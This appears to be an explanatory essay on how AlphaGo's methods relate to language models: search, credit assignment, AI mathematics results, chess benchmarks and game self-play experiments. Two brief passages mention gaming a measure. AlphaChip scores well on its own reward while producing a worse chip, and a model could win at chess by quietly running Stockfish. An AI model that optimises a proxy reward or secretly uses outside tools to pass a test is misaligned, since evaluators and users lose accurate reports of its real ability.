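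Guo and colleagues give two reasons why the search failed. The first is that a text can continue in far more ways than a game. With 250 legal moves per turn, looking two moves ahead in Go gives 62,500 sequences, while two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10 billion. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The second is that a value network is harder to train for text. In Go, it can learn how good a position is from millions of finished games, but it is much harder to tell whether half an argument will lead to a correct answer. The researchers caution that their failure does not show the approach can't work.

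On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who had rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, pointed out a further problem with AlphaGo's search formula. The formula relies on counting how often the search has tried each move. A language model will probably never write the same long step twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1 and give the search little guidance.

Without a search, it is hard to know which parts of an answer deserve credit. Hassabis described this to Byford in 2016 as the credit assignment problem, since a Go player makes a hundred moves and then gets a single result. Jang illustrated it with two equally good programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games, and the only real difference is one clever move in one game. If training encourages every move the winner made, that move is one useful example among thousands of uninformative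 ones.

AlphaGo Zero largely avoids this problem because its search gives the network a specific correction for every move, even in a game it loses. R1's training has no equivalent. Comparing answers within a group removes some of the noise, because a problem that the model always solves has no effect. But within a correct answer, every token gets the same credit, including those in a mistaken line of reasoning that the model later abandoned.

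Patel suggested that language models may learn to do a kind of search in their own text, by trying an approach, seeing that it fails and going back. R1-Zero's longer answers fit this description. Jang thought explicit search might return in some form, and that it would suit mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation. So far, only practice and results that a program can check have clearly carried over from the Go method to language models.

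### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into Lean and had taken days to solve some of them. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit.

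The companies described their methods only in outline. Hassabis writes that Gemini won gold with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he does not say which. When Google announced the result, it mentioned reinforcement learning on proofs and a mode that explores several solutions at once. OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power while the model worked on its answer. Both accounts are consistent with the kind of training DeepSeek published, but outsiders can't tell how much tree search contributed to either model.

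In 2026 language models moved on to problems that no mathematician had solved. One was the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can make five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

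The best-known result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed it.

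These successes were part of a wider trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. The analysis also tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something is always true. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

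Anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the companies have not published how they trained the models behind these results. It is also unclear how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The results are strong evidence of what language models can do in mathematics, but much weaker evidence for AlphaGo's method, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they used.

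### The research assistants Hassabis wanted

In 2016 Hassabis also hoped for AI research assistants that would take over much of the drudgery of science. Jang's project shows how far this had come by early 2026. He rebuilt AlphaGo mostly with the help of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which wrote the tree search, ran experiments from short descriptions, plotted the results and suggested explanations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang estimated that work that had once taken a DeepMind team and millions of dollars could now be done with a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Part of the saving came from training against KataGo, a strong opponent that DeepMind did not have in 2016.

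The models were worse at deciding what to try next. They tended to continue with an unpromising approach without reconsidering it, and Jang often had to ask them the right question to find faults in the system. He thought stronger models might not have this weakness, and several have appeared since.

Google has built a more specialised assistant called AI co-scientist, in which several copies of a language model propose hypotheses and debate them. Hassabis reports that it analysed decades of literature and independently reached a hypothesis about antibiotic resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. This is impressive, but one success that the company chose to publicise does not show how often the system's ideas are right. Hassabis traces its search and reasoning to AlphaGo. The resemblance is loose, because a debate between hypotheses has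 no rules that determine the winner, as Go does.

AI research assistants have come from language models rather than game-playing systems. They can do much of the drudgery Hassabis had in mind, and they can do it in many fields because their pretraining is broad.

### Language models at the chessboard

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played one game brilliantly but could do nothing else. General language models can now do many things, but they play chess worse than a program that runs on a phone.

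They were very weak until recently. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, found that only one of the models they rated, OpenAI's o3, could beat the average player on the website chess.com. Newer models are much better. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each model play 32 games against chess programs of known strength and estimated its rating on the scale of another website, Lichess:

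| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |

Gemini would beat most amateurs, but at these ratings a typical grandmaster would score about 95 per cent against it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, so the best current models may be stronger.

Chess programs are far ahead of both. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3,652 in April 2026, on a computer scale that does not match the Lichess one. It also cites a DeepMind chess network that reached 2,895 on Lichess without looking ahead. That network would score about 98 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

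In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini avoided a serious mistake 89 per cent of the time. But a game may last 40 moves, and if each carried an 11 per cent risk of a serious mistake, Gemini would play only about one game in a hundred without making one.

Skill at one game is also a poor guide to a language model's skill at another. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, compared leading models of February 2026 at chess and at two-player poker. The chess ratings are relative, with the weakest model set at 0. The poker figures show average winnings per 100 hands, in units of the larger compulsory bet:

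| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| o3 | 1,009 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 |

The model that played chess best lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models for programming, came near the bottom at chess but made a profit at poker. The weakest chess models often attempted illegal moves, especially later in the game, when positions no longer resembled the standard openings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that some of these models needed more than ten retries to finish a game.

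Methods from game-playing AI can make a small language model much better at chess. Bhaskar and colleagues connected one to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The combined model, called QUEEN, explained a position and then the positions that would follow its three most promising moves. Another language model merged these explanations into a better one, and QUEEN trained on the result. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697, nearly that of the median grandmaster.

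This is close to AlphaZero's loop of searching and then learning from the search. DeepSeek could not get that loop to work for general reasoning, but it is much easier to try in chess, because a position has only a few dozen legal moves and Stockfish can identify the bad ones.

The general models in *Game Arena* had to choose their moves without other software. In ordinary use, many language models can write and run programs, so one that had to win a chess game could start Stockfish and copy its moves.

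## The renewed claim that self-play leads to general AI

Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, think this source is running out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they forecast that a new generation of AI agents would gain "superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". By experience they mean data that a program collects by acting and observing the results. One way to collect it is self-play, in which the program plays against a copy of itself. They wrote that this era was about to begin, but gave no date for the superhuman agents.

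Crouse (2025) writes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* that the essay comes from a forthcoming MIT Press book and builds on AlphaProof. AlphaProof suits the argument well because it learned mostly from its own attempts at proofs, which Lean could check.

### What the argument assumes

TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) summarises the argument's starting point, which is that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing and developers need another method. Silver and Sutton add that human data cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Both points make an alternative more valuable, but they do not show that one will work. Language models have also improved quickly since their essay appeared, partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which already counts as learning from experience.

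Experience must also be plentiful, as it is in Go and in Lean but not in a hospital. Silver and Sutton accept that the physical world sets a limit, noting that a new drug would still need trials in people. They count the delay as a safety benefit because it would slow AI's self-improvement.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured results instead of people's opinions of an answer. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. These measurements are easy to collect, but they are not the goal itself. A person who walks further on an injured knee would score well. AlphaChip had this problem when it beat a human expert on its own score but produced a worse chip. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's feedback adjust the reward over time. That could correct some mistakes, but it would also bring back the human judgement they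 want to rely on less.

Finally, they expect agents to pursue goals over months or years and to plan with a learned model of the world. MuZero learned such a model, but from games it could play very quickly. Longer-term goals also make credit assignment harder, because a health adviser might have to work out how much each suggestion it made over a year contributed to a single result.

All these assumptions hold reasonably well in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has already succeeded. For self-play to produce general AI, either the assumptions must also hold in many other fields, or skills learned where answers are easy to check must carry over to fields where answers are hard to check.

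### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major investment).

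The company had hired six more people as "cofounders" by September. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, so it is an awkward precedent for learning without human data. The investment is not evidence that the method will work, because investors often accept a high risk of failure for a chance of an enormous return.

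### Which systems descend from AlphaGo

Supporters of the argument can point to AlphaGo's successors as evidence that its method works widely, so it matters which systems used that method. In his tenth-anniversary essay of March 2026, Hassabis writes that DeepMind has applied AlphaGo's approach to many areas of science and mathematics. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture and also includes Gemini's mathematical work, the AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. He mentions AlphaFold earlier in the essay, as the project DeepMind took up after Go. He does not say that it used AlphaGo's method, though a reader could easily conclude that it did.

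He expects that combining Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold will be critical for artificial general intelligence. He gives AlphaGo's method a smaller role than Silver and Sutton give to experience.

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, counts fewer programs as descendants of AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) includes AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaProof and AlphaChip, which brought improvements of 5 to 30 per cent in their fields. She also includes two uses of MuZero, compressing YouTube videos and allocating memory on chips, each with a gain of about 4 per cent. Despite their names, AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve and AlphaCode (an earlier program that wrote solutions to programming contests) do not seem to Dean to have inherited AlphaGo's ideas.

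The clearest disagreement is over AlphaEvolve. It uses a language model to suggest changes to a program, runs and scores each new version, and bases further suggestions on the best ones. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for the best move. Both systems search and score automatically, but AlphaEvolve has no opponent, does not look ahead through a tree of moves, and does not train its language model on the results. It nevertheless found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. AlphaTensor had beaten Strassen at that size only in arithmetic with 0 and 1. Dean is right to leave AlphaEvolve out on grounds of method, though including AlphaChip is generous because AlphaChip does not use tree search.

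Much of the dispute disappears once method, people and inspiration are separate:

| What came from AlphaGo | Systems |
|---|---|
| The method: learned networks, practice and tree search | MuZero, AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaProof |
| Part of the method | AlphaChip, which uses reinforcement learning without tree search |
| People, but not the method | AlphaFold 2, AlphaCode |
| Inspiration, but not the method | AlphaFold 2, AlphaEvolve, AI co-scientist |
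| Unclear from what DeepMind has published | Gemini's olympiad system |

Dean points out that AlphaGo combined fairly standard techniques on a very large scale. One of them, reinforcement learning, is much older than AlphaGo, so developers who use it to train a language model are not necessarily building on research on Go.

### Teaching a language model to play

Several groups have tested the claim about transfer directly. They train a language model on games and then give it mathematics problems. In the best-known experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three games: noughts and crosses, a poker game with only three cards, and a negotiation over wood and gold. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. A win earned 1 point and a loss −1, and training used this score:

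score = result − average result for that side in that game

If a win at noughts and crosses counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the player who moves first might average 0.3. Subtracting that average makes a win worth 0.7 and a loss −1.3, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and did worse on other tests.

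The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After it played the games, its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers gained 1.4.

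Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but their model's improvement levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. They also trained the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. This raised the average to 39.7, a gain more than half as large as the one from self-play. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on self-play.

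### A smaller gain in a second laboratory

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, repeated the SPIRAL experiment with the original team's code and the same starting model. The gain over the eight tests was about 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original. One mathematics score did not change, and another fell from 50 to 45 per cent. The work partially replicates the original result, but the researchers were promoting a rival method.

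That method, Stratagem, also uses self-play but has GPT-4 judge the reasoning in each game. A remark such as "King beats Queen" earns little credit because it is useful only in cards. Listing the possible cases and working out the average result of each earns more. Stratagem did better than the repeated SPIRAL experiment, but part of its reward came from GPT-4, which had learned from human text, so its result is weaker evidence for learning from play alone.

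Some of the tests are also very small. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems, Stratagem raised the model's score from 10 to 20 per cent, a gain of three problems.

### Learning from a game program's search

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct way to transfer the game method to language models. They trained MuZero-style programs by self-play on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They then turned the programs' searches into text that explained the best move, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply, and trained the models on these explanations.

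Qwen3-4B-Base again improved considerably. But Molfetta and colleagues also ran a valuable control, in which the examples came from a bot that followed simple rules, without self-play or search. That version achieved 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics. The results for this model on the same six mathematics tests are:

| Training | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, original experiment | 32.4 | 42.9 |
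| SPIRAL, repeated by the Stratagem team | 31.1 | 35.0 |
| Stratagem | 31.1 | 41.8 |
| Explanations from self-play and search | 24.1 | 36.6 |
| Examples from the rule-following bot | 24.1 | 33.9 |

These comparisons are uncertain. In the first column, the same model scored 24.1 in one laboratory and 32.4 in another before any game training, a difference nearly as large as most of the gains. Scores depend on how researchers word the questions and read the answers, and a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may give a correct answer in the wrong form. Some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

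Game training raised the score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 51.4 when the model answered without long reasoning. With its existing reasoning mode switched on, the model scored 74.9 without game training, which then added only 0.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 0.3 points after game training.

### Snake, rotation and a hundred other games

Training on games can improve a model's performance on other tasks even without self-play. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on the video game Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object had turned. A separate program generated the Snake positions, and the model earned rewards for identifying the best and worst moves. After training on both games, its average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent in mathematics and from 44.8 to 57.1 per cent in geometry.

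The instructions for Snake included advice written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Xie and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training on Snake alone:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 |
| Rewards for randomly chosen answers | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Rewards for correct answers, without the advice | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers, with the advice | 49.4 | 55.0 |
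| Imitation of correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 |

The geometry gain is good evidence that something useful carried over from the game, since random rewards produced only a small improvement. In mathematics, the game alone added just 0.3 points, and most of the small total gain depended on advice from a model that was already good at mathematics.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment with a better comparison. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them all on 3,100 reasoning problems from a collection called Reasoning Gym. The model scored 56.0 per cent before training, 63.5 after the games, 62.3 after the mathematics and 59.0 after the programming. The games may have had an advantage because they can generate endless new positions, while the 100 mathematics problems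 stay the same. Reasoning Gym also includes puzzles and games. On separate tests of contest mathematics and software repair, the changes were too uncertain to show a benefit.

Training on logic puzzles has produced a larger effect on hard mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the share of very hard olympiad problems a model could solve rose from 16 to 36 per cent, though its training included no mathematics after pretraining. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, so these figures don't measure how reliably the model solves them. How far reinforcement learning carries over to other fields "remains actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

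### What a pretrained model changes

AlphaGo knew no mathematics, so playing Go could not have made it better at the subject. Because a language model already knows some mathematics, a game only has to improve how it uses that knowledge. Liu and colleagues found a possible example in the habit of working through cases one by one. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72 per cent of the game records they examined and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. Calculating average outcomes carried over less well, appearing in 78 per cent of the game records but only 28 per cent of the solutions. GPT-4.1 classified the records and solutions, and the figures do not prove that working through cases caused the higher scores.

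A language model is more like a child taking chess lessons than like AlphaGo, because both the model and the child bring knowledge from elsewhere. The apparent benefits of chess lessons shrank when researchers gave the comparison group another activity. The rule-following bot provides a similar comparison for language models, and most of the gain remained without self-play.

The most likely explanation is that these games mainly help a model use abilities it gained in pretraining. That would account for the small gains in models that already reason well. It would also weaken Silver and Sutton's argument, which depends on experience taking models beyond what human data can teach. But the models were small and trained only briefly, so the experiments cannot rule out larger effects from much more practice. SPIRAL used about 51,000 samples of play, whereas AlphaGo Zero played millions of games.

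### The case for human data

The strongest practical objection to starting from experience is that it takes too many resources, which led Zaremba to favour pretraining after his work on OpenAI's robot hand. DeepSeek's failure with smaller models also suggests that reinforcement learning needs to start from a capable model.

People can also produce more human data when developers need it, as they did with demonstrations for household robots, which had no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from.

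Some methods called self-play also depend on human data more than their name suggests. In self-play fine-tuning, a model learns to make its answers more like reference examples and less like those of its previous version. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. One would expect this from imitation, since the model has less to learn as its answers approach the examples. Self-play in a game does not have this limit, because a player can always try to beat a stronger opponent.

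Silver and Sutton can fairly reply that human data cannot contain a proof nobody has found. Experience may therefore be essential for going beyond human knowledge, even if human data is the easier way to reach it. Their word "predominantly" allows for combining the two, as AlphaProof did by learning from text and human proofs before it practised. The stronger claim is that general ability can come from experience with little or no human data, and no system has yet shown this. AlphaZero learned without human games, but each of its trained networks could play only one game.
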